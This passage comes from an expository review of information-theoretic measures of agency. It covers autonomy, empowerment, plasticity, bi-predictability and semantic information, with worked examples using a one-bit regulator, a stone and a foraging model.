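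They then changed the environment to two squares, one lit and one dark, with the light switching sides about once every 32 steps, and used a genetic algorithm to evolve agents to stay in the light. The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations with 100 agents at each of 36 strengths of coupling between agent and environment. Among the 20 best agents at each strength, most had $\mathcal{A} = 0$, except at a coupling near 1, where most had a positive score. Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task is barely solvable at that coupling, but too noisy for an agent that only reacts. At stronger couplings, the agents were better at staying in the light, and most again scored zero.

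So a positive $\mathcal{A}$ was not necessary for success at the task, and the most successful agents mostly lacked it. The formula also doesn't distinguish between causes of a shift in the boundary. Since $\mathcal{A}$ is twice the smaller of the average excess of $\Phi_{SM}$ over $\Phi_{SME}$ and the average excess of $\Phi_{SME}$ over $\Phi_{SM}$, any alternation in which of the two is larger raises it, including alternation that starts with random changes in $E$. Testing the idea that an agent opens and closes its own loops with the world would require intervening on the agent and on the environment separately and comparing how far each intervention shifts the boundary.

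### Stones and crystals

An obvious objection to all measures of self-determination is that a stone scores highly on them. A marked stone keeps its mark whatever the weather, so across many stones, half marked 0 and half marked 1, $A^*$ and $A_0$ are both 1 bit and $nC$ is zero. The causal versions give the same result, because if an experimenter changes the mark, it stays changed. A crystal with a million sites, each equally likely to be filled or vacant and then frozen, scores a million bits. The score also depends on the sample. Someone who watches only one such crystal will measure zero, because its state never varies, so there is no uncertainty for its past to remove.

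Integrated information does better on this crystal. If the sites don't affect each other, cutting the crystal in two doesn't change its dynamics, so $\Phi$ is zero. But $\Phi$ is also zero for the regulator, which, unlike the crystal, responds to something.

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, argue that a system's effect on its surroundings is a poor sign of agency because it is no different in principle from wind eroding a rock. They would instead compare how much the system and its surroundings each influence the system's next state. The marked stone's own influence is 1 bit and that of its surroundings is 0, so the comparison alone doesn't exclude it. The stone is excluded only because they restrict the comparison to systems whose processes keep regenerating the organisation that produced them.

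*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) defines the history of an individual in a cellular automaton as a chain of regions in which each region's contents nearly determine the next. A window drifting across an empty part of the grid meets this definition, because its contents never change. Doubrovinski therefore adds the requirement that changes made to an earlier region carry forward into the later one. The empty window fails this requirement because writing something into it doesn't change the contents of the region it drifts to next. The requirement also separates exact copies, such as the identical solar panels that Zarncke's method merged, because covering one panel doesn't affect the output of the others. But a stone easily meets the requirement, because any scratch made on it remains.

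Krakauer and colleagues think the missing ingredient is robustness, meaning mechanisms that monitor a system's internal state and correct deviations. Suppose a device stores one bit, which noise has a 10% chance of flipping at each step. After ten steps, the stored bit shares only 0.008 bits of information with its original value. If the device instead keeps three copies and resets them all to the majority value at each step, it still shares 0.242 bits with the original after ten steps. The stone may keep its mark for longer than either device, but only because it is hard. If one of three marks on a stone were damaged, nothing would use the other two to repair it.

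The measures partly penalize repair, though. A heating system that returns a room to 20° from any starting temperature erases all information about that starting temperature, so the causal version of $A^*$, applied to the temperature, is zero. The three-copy device loses two of the three bits that an experimenter writes into it, whereas the stone would keep all three. To credit repair, a measure has to reward a system for keeping information about the variables it preserves and for losing information about the damage it removes. Information theory alone doesn't determine which variables belong in which group.

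The three-copy device is also limited because somebody else built it and chose the bit. Albantakis cites Margaret Boden's distinction between how far internal mechanisms mediate a system's responses, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself, and how far it can modify them. The device has only the first. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) starts from autopoiesis, in which a living system continually produces the parts that make it up. Neither the stone nor the device does anything like this. John Collier's *What is Autonomy?* defines an autonomous system as one that uses its own information to modify itself and its surroundings in ways that help it survive. The device would last just as long if its three copies held the opposite bit, so its memory, however well protected, makes no difference to its survival.

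## Measuring control over the surroundings

Control is the influence of a system's actions on its surroundings. A marked stone determines its own next state almost perfectly, but it does nothing to the world around it. The best-known measure of control is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it gives them more options. Empowerment counts such options in bits, whatever the options are for. It is the capacity of the channel from a system's possible actions to what it later senses. With $A_t$ for the action and $O_{t+1}$ for the observation one step later, the one-step form is

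$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t;O_{t+1}).$$

The channel from actions to observations has to be causal, so the probability of each observation should come from imposing the action, or from data in which nothing else could link the action and the observation. An effect that the system can't sense doesn't add to the score.

One action often changes too little to be informative. The $n$-step form therefore treats a whole sequence of actions as a single input and takes the last observation as the output:

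$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};O_{t+n}).$$

If every action has exactly one outcome, this measure reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the system can reach. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated it with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. On a large open grid, five steps can take such an agent to any of 61 squares, which gives 5.93 bits. In a corner it can reach only 21 squares, or 4.39 bits. If the agent on the open grid could sense only which column it was in, it would have 11 distinguishable outcomes and 3.46 bits.

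The corner and the open grid are different states of one world, so it makes sense to score them separately. The state-dependent form does this by fixing the state $w$ of the world:

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O \mid w).$$

Suppose the one-bit regulator senses the result $X$ after it acts. The capacity from $A$ to $X$ is 0 bits if the disturbance $D$ is unknown and 1 bit if $D$ is known, as in the earlier experiment in which a coin toss set the action. Salge and colleagues also define an intermediate form of empowerment for a system with access to only part of the state. With the regulator's sensor reading, the effect of each action can be predicted correctly nine times in ten, so the capacity is 0.531 bits. More information about the state never lowers average empowerment, and here it raises it from 0 to 0.531 to 1 bit.

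These numbers depend on treating $X$ as an observation. The regulator's actual sensor reads only the disturbance, which the action never affects, so by the strict definition its empowerment is zero in every state. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make the choice of observation explicit by adding a "sensor" to the formula that selects which parts of the future state count.

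### Why capacity, and how to compute it

Measuring the mutual information is simpler if we assume that the system picks its actions uniformly at random, but the result can understate the system's control. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With uniform choice, the outcome is almost always the same, and the mutual information is only about 0.056 nats, or 0.08 bits. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) But the agent can bring about either outcome. Capacity gives the right answer of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the maximising distribution puts half of its probability on the action that leads to the second state.

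The difference between the capacity and the value under uniform choice grows with the time horizon. In Jung and colleagues' three-state example, one state offers two actions with distinct outcomes, but many longer action sequences end in a trap. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, and choosing uniformly among them yields the equivalent of only 1.14 distinct outcomes, while the capacity stays at 2.

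The standard way to find the maximising distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two engineers published independently in 1972:

1. Start with a distribution $p_0(a)$ that gives every action the same probability.
2. For each action, compute how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes under the current distribution: $d_k(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p_k(o)}$, where $p_k(o) = \sum_a p_k(a)\,p(o \mid a)$.
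3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d_k(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\sum_a p_k(a)\,d_k(a)$, the current estimate of the capacity, stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, the odd action starts with $d = \log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits and each of the others with 0.0145 bits. Step 3 multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and the others' by 1.01. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half, so the algorithm finishes in one round.

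Noise makes the algorithm converge more slowly. Suppose a lever moves a flag half of the time when someone pulls it, and never otherwise. If the person pulls it half of the time, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. The first round of the algorithm lowers the probability of pulling from 0.5 to 0.464, the second lowers it to 0.441, and the probability converges to 0.4, where the capacity is 0.322 bits. There, $d$ is the same for both actions, so shifting probability between them can't increase the mutual information.

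The main practical obstacle is the number of action sequences. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten steps. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the computation required for each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

Continuous quantities need a further assumption. If a robot's position could take any value and its sensors were perfect, every action would have a distinguishable outcome, and empowerment would always be at its maximum. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to deterministic simulations. Shah and colleagues also treat the effect of actions as small and linear, and limit the total power $P$ of the actions. For a single sensed quantity, the capacity is then

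$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2P}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $g$ is the effect of a unit of action and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $g^2P/\sigma^2 = 15$, the capacity is 2 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the noise raises it to 2.97 bits without any change in the system's actions. The assumed noise is thus part of the frame, and two continuous systems are comparable only if the measurer had a good reason for the noise level in each.

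### What a system could do and what it does

Empowerment describes what a system could do. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate the channel's capacity, and the system need never act that way. Someone who sits beside an open door all day has the same empowerment as someone who keeps going in and out. When the disturbance is known, the regulator, the rewired regulator that nearly always fails, and a device that acts at random all have a capacity of 1 bit, because they can take the same two actions in the same world.

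This works well for a robot with a replaceable program, because we can hold the body fixed and imagine other programs. It's harder to justify for an embedded system. The regulator's wiring makes $A$ equal $S$, so once the sensor has read 1, the action can't be 0. The 1-bit figure ignores the wiring and assumes that anything could set the actuator. If we count the wiring as part of the channel, the regulator has only one possible action for each reading, so the channel's capacity given the reading is zero. The laws of physics don't determine where the controller stops and the actuator begins, so the set of "possible actions" is another choice of frame.

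Much of the research on empowerment uses it to generate behaviour rather than to measure agency. An agent that always moves towards states of higher empowerment avoids getting stuck, and it also avoids death, which counts as a state of zero empowerment. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment in a standard simulation of a taxi on a $5 \times 5$ grid. Empowerment was generally higher in the centre than in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger was aboard, because the taxi had the extra option of picking up or dropping off the passenger there. The program was given no information that these places mattered. In a pole-balancing simulation, an agent following the same principle held the pole upright.

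Shah and colleagues extended the idea to several agents, each of which treats the others' actions as noise in its own channel. When two mechanically coupled pendulums each maximised their own empowerment, they cooperated if their strengths were similar, but one dominated if they were unequal in strength. A simulated flock of 125 agents split into two bands heading in opposite directions. These results show that maximising empowerment can produce organised behaviour, but not that organised behaviour in nature arises this way. Salge and colleagues say the evidence for their own hypotheses about organisms is not yet conclusive.

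### How much entropy feedback can remove

We have to include what a system senses to measure the control it actually exerts. The regulator meets Touchette and Lloyd's bound, which follows from a short argument about entropy.

Suppose the world starts in state $D$, the controller takes action $A$, and the result is $X$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest fall in entropy that any one fixed action can cause, whatever the distribution of the starting state. Among the occasions when the action is $a$, the starting state has the distribution $p(d \mid a)$, and the controller applies the same fixed action to all of them. So

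$$H(X \mid A=a) \ge H(D \mid A=a) - \Delta.$$

Averaging over the actions gives $H(X \mid A) \ge H(D \mid A) - \Delta$. Someone who doesn't know the action can't on average be less uncertain about the result than someone who does, so $H(X) \ge H(X \mid A)$. Since $H(D \mid A) = H(D) - I(D;A)$, we get

$$H(D) - H(X) \le \Delta + I(D;A).$$

For the regulator, $\Delta$ is 0 and $I(D;A)$ is 0.531 bits, which is exactly the fall in entropy that we found earlier.

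The definition of $\Delta$ has to cover every starting distribution, as Touchette and Lloyd explain in the longer of their two papers. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One action moves the ball to box 1 if it is in box 2, and otherwise does nothing. The other moves it from box 3 or 4 to box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. If the controller doesn't know where the ball is, either action lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. If it learns whether the ball is in the first two boxes or the last two, it can always put the ball in box 1. This removes all 2 bits, so one bit of information has improved control by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds because $\Delta = 1$. The first action removes a full bit when the ball is equally likely to be in box 1 or 2, and the second does so when it is equally likely to be in box 3 or 4.

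A controller can also waste information. Touchette and Lloyd define its efficiency as the entropy it removes beyond what the best blind control would remove, divided by the information it gathers. The regulator's efficiency is 1 when the disturbance is a fair bit. If the disturbance is 1 only one time in ten, the sensor still gathers 0.211 bits, but the result is a failure one time in ten with or without the regulator, so the entropy doesn't fall and the efficiency is 0. The action and the result then share the wasted 0.211 bits, because the regulator is wrong half of the time when the sensor reads 1 and it flips the disturbance, but rarely wrong when the sensor reads 0.

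For continuous quantities, the entropy a controller removes also depends on how it uses its sensor readings. Suppose a quantity varies around zero, and the noise in its sensor has the same variance as the quantity itself. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the quantity. A controller that subtracts the whole reading replaces the original variation with the sensor's noise, which is just as large, so it removes no entropy. Subtracting half the reading instead removes half a bit, the most that the controller's information allows.

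Controlling a chaotic system without observing it may only make things worse. Touchette and Lloyd consider a system in which every available action stretches small differences by a factor of at least $2^{\lambda}$ on average per step. The controller must gather at least $\lambda$ bits per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

The bound applies to a single step of control. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak, because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the present action. The bound also concerns entropy and not success, so it treats the rewired regulator as a perfectly efficient controller. (Energy doesn't come into it either, although lowering a system's entropy has a physical cost.)

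### Plasticity, the reverse of empowerment

When a system reacts to what it senses, its surroundings influence it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) measures this influence with the same mathematics as empowerment, but in the reverse direction.

Their definition has to handle feedback. As *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts, the original form of empowerment assumes that the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance, and Philippe Capdepuy later replaced mutual information with directed information:

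$$I(A \to O) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,O_t \mid O_1,\dots,O_{t-1}).$$

Each term measures only how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next observation based on earlier ones. Suppose the regulator's disturbance is unknown but stays the same for two steps. A sequence of two actions chosen in advance gives no information about the second result. But a system that acts once, observes the result and works out the disturbance can then choose the second result. The directed information from the actions to the two results can reach 1 bit, all of it from the second step.

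Plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions, maximised over a set of environments. Empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, maximised over a set of agents that share an architecture. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They also prove that the two quantities trade off against each other.

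The regulator shows how such a trade-off can arise. Suppose the system observes its reading $S$, acts, and then observes the result $X$. The two flows of information add up to what the action shares with both observations:

$$I(S;A) + I(A;X \mid S) = I(A;S,X) \le H(A) \le 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The regulator copies its reading, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. When a system's readings fully determine its action, an observer who knows those readings learns nothing new from the action about what comes next. A device that ignores its reading and chooses its action by coin toss has 0 bits in the first term and 0.531 in the second.

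Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is best thought of as an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both greater than zero. The regulator meets this condition if its architecture includes every rule for turning readings into actions, since its empowerment is then 0.531 bits, but not if the architecture contains only its actual rule. Plasticity and empowerment swap places when we exchange the agent and the environment, so whenever a system meets the condition, its environment does too. A bacterium and the drop of water around it would both be agents. This seems hard to accept, and it conflicts with the requirement in *Defining Agency* that the agent be the active side of the interaction.

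### Influence without attainment

Empowerment doesn't take goals into account, and having many options is of little use to someone who wants none of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) works out how empowerment relates to the ability to reach goals. In the paper's setting, a robot is trying to help a person without knowing which of $N$ possible goals the person has. The person's capability for a goal is the probability of reaching it when they pursue it.

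The link between the two is "goal revelation", the mutual information $I(G;\xi)$ between the person's goal $G$ and the sequence of states $\xi$ that follows. If people usually reach the goals they pursue, someone who sees the outcome can usually guess the goal. Let $e$ be the average probability of failure over $N$ equally likely goals, no two of which can be achieved together. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives a minimum for revelation,

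$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability $e$, and $B$ counts as zero once failure is as common as it would be under random guessing. The goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so revelation can't exceed the directed information from the actions to the states, which can't exceed empowerment $\mathcal{E}$. Altogether,

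$$B \le I(G;\xi) \le I(A \to \xi) \le \mathcal{E}.$$

High capability therefore guarantees some empowerment, but empowerment doesn't guarantee high capability, as one of their examples shows. In it, the person has three steps to reach one of four goals. In the first version of the world, the robot blocks every goal but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives $8^3 = 512$ different histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the second version, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach any goal at any step. The person reaches one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, which gives only 13 histories and 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first version, in which the person can't reach any goal.

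Revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose we add a dial to the regulator that lets a user choose whether $X$ should be 0 or 1. The device succeeds nine times in ten, and the result carries 0.531 bits about the user's choice. The minimum $B$, the revelation and the empowerment are all 0.531 bits. If someone reverses the dial, the user gets the wrong result nine times in ten. Revelation and empowerment stay at 0.531 bits, because the result still carries the same amount of information about the setting, but $B$ falls to zero.

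Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the guaranteed minimum 0.274. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of the environments. These environments contained no irrelevant switches or reversed dials, so agreement would probably be worse in realistic ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the language model Claude carried out the derivations under the direction of one of them. Readers can check the example with the switches independently by counting the histories by hand.

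### Bi-predictability

A different proposal measures influence in both directions at once. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define bi-predictability as the share of all the information in an interaction that links its beginning to its outcome. With $Z$ for the present state, $A$ for the action and $Z'$ for the next state,

$$P = \frac{I(Z,A;Z')}{H(Z)+H(A)+H(Z')}.$$

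$P$ can't exceed one half, because the numerator can't be larger than either $H(Z')$ or $H(Z)+H(A)$, and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum. $P$ equals one half only if the present state and action are independent, together determine the next state, and can both be recovered from it.

A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, has no actions and follows deterministic laws, so in theory it should score 0.5. In two batches of 300 simulations, Hafez and colleagues measured averages of 0.476 and 0.473, and they attribute the shortfall to dividing continuous variables into bins. Trained programs controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, scored 0.33. They interpret this lower score as a result of the programs' ability to choose actions.

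They also used $P$ to detect disturbances. They disturbed the runner in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to its sensors, and set off an alarm when $P$ or one of three related quantities left its normal range. Over 168 trials, this detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for an alarm based on the runner's reward. The median delay was 42 time windows instead of 184. Four quantities have more chances to set off an alarm than one, so the detection rates aren't quite a fair comparison. But $P$ alone had a median delay of 74 windows, still much shorter than the reward's. In conversations between language models, $P$ followed the similarity of the texts more closely than another model's judgement of their quality. $P$ seems to be a useful sign that an interaction has changed.

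The claim that it identifies agency is much weaker. Hafez and colleagues set three conditions for an agent. It must have a choice, so that the state doesn't fully determine the action: $H(A \mid Z) > 0$. Its actions must have an effect: $I(A;Z' \mid Z) > 0$. Finally, prediction must be asymmetric, meaning that the uncertainty about the next state given the present state and action differs from the uncertainty in the reverse direction:

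$$\Delta H = H(Z' \mid Z,A) - H(Z,A \mid Z') \ne 0.$$

They regard this asymmetry as a sign of directed intervention. But both terms equal the joint entropy of all three variables minus something, so the joint entropy cancels:

$$\Delta H = H(Z') - H(Z,A) = H(Z') - H(Z) - H(A \mid Z).$$

If the system is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, then $H(Z') = H(Z)$, and $\Delta H$ is $-H(A \mid Z)$. The third condition then repeats the first. The equality also explains the experimental results, because over a long recording the list of next states is the list of present states shifted by one step, so the two have almost the same entropy whatever the system does. The pendulum has no actions, so its asymmetry has to be close to zero, as Hafez and colleagues found. The runner's value of $-0.56$ mostly measures how much its actions vary when its binned state stays the same,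 and random actions that varied as much would produce the same asymmetry.

Stationarity also lowers the maximum of $P$ to $H(Z)/(2H(Z)+H(A))$. If states and actions have equal entropy, this maximum is one third. The runner's value of 0.33 could therefore be due mostly to the third variable in the denominator.

For the regulator, $P$ depends heavily on what we call the state. If the state is the sensor reading and the outcome is $X$, $P = 0$ because neither the reading nor the action carries information about $X$. The regulator also fails the first condition, since its reading determines its action. If the state is the disturbance, $P = 0.469/2.469 = 0.19$. The table takes the disturbance as the state and compares the regulator with three variants.

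| Device | Success rate | $P$ | Choice (bits) | Effect (bits) | $\Delta H$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.469 | 0.469 | −1 |
| Rewired regulator | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.469 | 0.469 | −1 |
| Random action | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Regulator with a perfect sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The device that acts at random has the highest $P$, and the perfect regulator has the lowest, because its result never varies, leaving nothing to predict. The ordinary regulator counts as having a choice only because its sensor makes mistakes, so repairing the sensor would stop it from being an agent by these conditions. The asymmetry is the same in every row, but it equals $-H(A \mid Z)$ only for the device that acts at random, because for the other three the result has a different entropy from the disturbance. A stone with a permanent mark, equally likely to be 0 or 1, would score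 higher than all four devices. Its score would be exactly one half, because it takes no actions and its present and next states are identical.

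## Measuring the information a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, base a measure of agency on the information a system needs to survive. They call any correlation between a system and its surroundings "syntactic information", and the part that the system needs to go on existing "semantic information". For example, a bird that forgets where it hid its winter food will probably starve, while a marked stone lasts just as long whatever surrounds it. To find the semantic information, one destroys some of the correlations and checks whether the system survives as well as before.

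### Scrambling what a system knows

The procedure takes six steps:

1. Divide the world into a system, with state $M_t$ at time $t$, and an environment, with state $E_t$.
2. Choose a time horizon $\tau$ and a viability function $V$, a number for how far the system still exists as itself at time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy, $V = -H(M_\tau)$.
3. Run the world from its actual starting distribution $p(m_0,e_0)$ and record the viability at $\tau$.
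4. Run it again with the starting pairs reshuffled, so that each system begins in an environment drawn at random from the same collection. The fall in viability is the value of the information.
5. Scramble only part of the correlation. Choose a function $\phi$ that merges some states of the environment into groups, and reshuffle only within each group. The system then knows which group it is in but nothing finer: $\hat p(m_0 \mid e_0) = p(m_0 \mid \phi(e_0))$.
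6. Repeat step 5 for every possible $\phi$, and plot the best viability against the information that remains. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount that still gives the actual viability. Dividing it by all the information the system held, $I(M_0;E_0)$, gives the semantic efficiency.

Suppose a system knows which of two places contains food, and also knows 1,000 bits of irrelevant facts about its environment. One can scramble the 1,000 bits without harming it, so it has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.001. (If it knows of two equally good meals and can only reach one, either piece of knowledge can go without loss, so spare copies hide what is needed.)

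In a slightly richer example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five locations, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which amounts to $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits of information. It walks towards the food, eats as soon as it is within one location of it, and dies if it hasn't eaten after five steps. Food in any of the three middle locations is already within reach, so it makes no difference if the agent confuses them. It only has to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes 1.37 bits. The semantic efficiency is therefore $1.37/2.32 = 0.59$.

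Scrambling everything lowers this agent's viability by 22.1 bits at $\tau = 5$. Under the model's rules, 24% of the scrambled agents starve, because the food is at one of the ends 40% of the time, and three of the five places the agent might then aim for leave the food out of reach. These deaths account for most of the drop in viability, because the simulation gives the dead state 100 bits of internal entropy to reflect that there are many more ways to be dead than alive. The value of the information therefore depends mostly on this assumed entropy, but the figure of 1.37 bits does not.

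In a second version, the agent walks away from where it believes the food is. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is $-13.7$ bits, because an agent with random beliefs would do better. The amount of semantic information measures how much of a system's information affects its survival, and the value shows whether the effect is good or bad.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of information's value to the amount of information held the thermodynamic multiplier. It compares the benefit of information with the least work that acquiring it could take, and it is 9.5 for the food-seeking agent. If a system must choose between two places, one of which contains a hamburger with a million joules of free energy, a single bit gains it half a million joules on average. At room temperature, that is about $10^{26}$ times the minimum work needed to acquire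 a bit.

### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

The theory applies to any physical system, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples include rocks and hurricanes. If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, they are no more likely to have crumbled into dust than if we had left them alone, so their information about their surroundings has almost no value. A hurricane is less inert, since a constant flow of energy from warm ocean to cold air sustains it. But if we move hurricanes to other warm oceans under other cool skies, they are in much the same condition an hour later, so their information also has little value.

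Birds that store food score high on this measure. If we move them to random places in the forest, the locations they remember no longer match their caches, and more of them die within a year.

The result for hurricanes depends on which surroundings are in the sample, because scrambling only reshuffles those. If the sample also included fading storms over land, scrambling would place some strong storms over land, where they would weaken, and hurricanes would appear to need information about their location. But hurricanes don't sense or use that information; they just have to be over warm water. A high value of stored information therefore doesn't establish that a system uses the information, and the low score for hurricanes is partly because every location in the sample suits them.

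### The regulator's semantic information

For the one-bit regulator, we count the result $X$ as part of the system, as an animal's temperature is part of the animal. The starting time is after the sensor has read the disturbance but before the device acts. Viability is the negative entropy of $X$, which is $-0.469$ bits. After scrambling, the sensor reading is unrelated to the disturbance, so $X$ is equally likely to take either value and viability falls to $-1$ bit. The information is therefore worth 0.531 bits. The disturbance has only two states, so the only possible merge destroys all the information the regulator has about the disturbance. All 0.531 bits are needed, and the efficiency is 1.

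The table also gives the value when viability is the probability that $X = 0$.

| Device | Information held (bits) | Value by entropy (bits) | Value by success rate | Semantic information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.531 |
| Rewired regulator | 0.531 | 0.531 | −0.4 | 0.531 |
| Same sensor, but random action | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator with a perfect sensor | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
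| Regulator, disturbance is 1 one time in ten | 0.211 | 0.333 | 0.144 | 0.211 |

These scores are more sensible than those for bi-predictability, which ranked the random device first and the perfect regulator last. Entropy still doesn't distinguish the regulator from the rewired one, but the success rate does.

The last row shows a problem with the baseline. This regulator does no better than having no regulator, yet scrambling gives its information a value of 0.333 bits, more than the regulator holds. This happens because a scrambled regulator keeps acting, but on false readings, and spoils results that would have been fine without it. The value of information therefore includes harm that the system would otherwise do to itself, so a system can score well just by needing accurate information to avoid that harm.

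### Stored and observed information

The bird's memory of its caches is stored semantic information, which the system already has when the clock starts. A bacterium swimming towards food relies instead on what it picks up along the way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this observed semantic information, and measure it by leaving the starting distribution alone and scrambling the transfer entropy from environment to system,

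$$\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} I(M_{t+1};E_t \mid M_t).$$

The partial scrambling works as before, except that $\phi$ now limits what the system can distinguish at every step. The regulator's 0.531 bits count as stored if the clock starts just after the sensor reading, and as observed if it starts just before.

This sum counts every effect of the environment on the system, including physical effects that are not observations. For example, the disturbance changes $X$ directly as well as through the sensor. Even if we count only the information that passes through the sensor, the amount the system appears to need depends on the kind of scrambling allowed. Suppose the regulator faces a new disturbance at each of ten steps and we measure the entropy of the final result. The sensor gathers 5.31 bits in total. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method applies the same $\phi$ at every step, so it can only keep all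 5.31 bits or none, and the regulator appears to need them all. But the final result depends only on the last reading. If we scrambled each step separately, we would find that the regulator needs 0.531 bits, and its efficiency would fall from 1 to 0.1.

### The forager

A full calculation requires the joint distribution of every state of the system and its environment, which is feasible only for tiny models. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the measure to a model of an organism's behaviour, by scrambling one sensor and simulating the consequences.

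The forager moves in a straight line across a square field, burns fuel at a constant rate, and dies when its tank is empty. Food appears at random places and decays. When a piece comes within the sensing radius $R$, the forager turns towards it and keeps going until it collects some food, which happens automatically within a smaller radius $r$. In the main simulations, $R$ was four times $r$, the field was $100r$ wide and held about 1,000 pieces of food, and each piece refilled a tenth of the tank. A full tank lasted for a distance of $20r$. Viability was the forager's expected lifetime.

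Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to the direction it turned. The error ranged uniformly from $-180\eta$ to $+180\eta$ degrees, so the sensor is perfect when $\eta = 0$ and useless when $\eta = 1$. The forager gains $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits of information when it detects food, so each halving of the possible error adds one bit. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 200 values of $\eta$, and the forager started each simulation with half a tank.

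As the noise increased, the expected lifetime at first hardly changed and then dropped sharply. The geometry explains where the drop begins. A forager heading for food at the edge of its sensing range will still pass within $r$ of it if the error in its direction is small enough, and the largest harmless error corresponds to

$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}.$$

With $R = 4r$, this is an error of up to 14.5 degrees either way, which gives $\eta_c = 0.080$ and a threshold of 3.64 bits per detection. Below the threshold, the forager sometimes misses its food and may starve before it finds more. The gain in lifetime per extra bit peaks near the threshold and is small on either side. A forager with a useless sensor lives on average for 0.83 of the time a full tank lasts, whereas simulated foragers on the plateau lived on average about 15 times as long as a full tank lasts.

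The threshold stayed the same at six speeds, and when foragers without a target wandered at random, searched intermittently, or varied their speed as some animals do. This is partly because the model's forager never looks again after choosing a direction, so whether it reaches the food depends only on its first aim and the two radii. A forager that could correct its course on the way would presumably need fewer bits per look.

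The plateau is also not quite flat. Even a forager that never misses travels slightly further when its aim is off. For food at the edge of sensing range, the extra distance is about 0.5% at 5 bits and 0.12% at 6 bits, and each further bit cuts it to a quarter. Every bit therefore helps a little, and a perfect sensor supplies infinitely many. All of them would count as semantic under the original definition, which requires exactly the same viability as before scrambling. The figure of 3.64 bits is meaningful only if we ignore small losses.

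### Bacteria, daisies and growing populations

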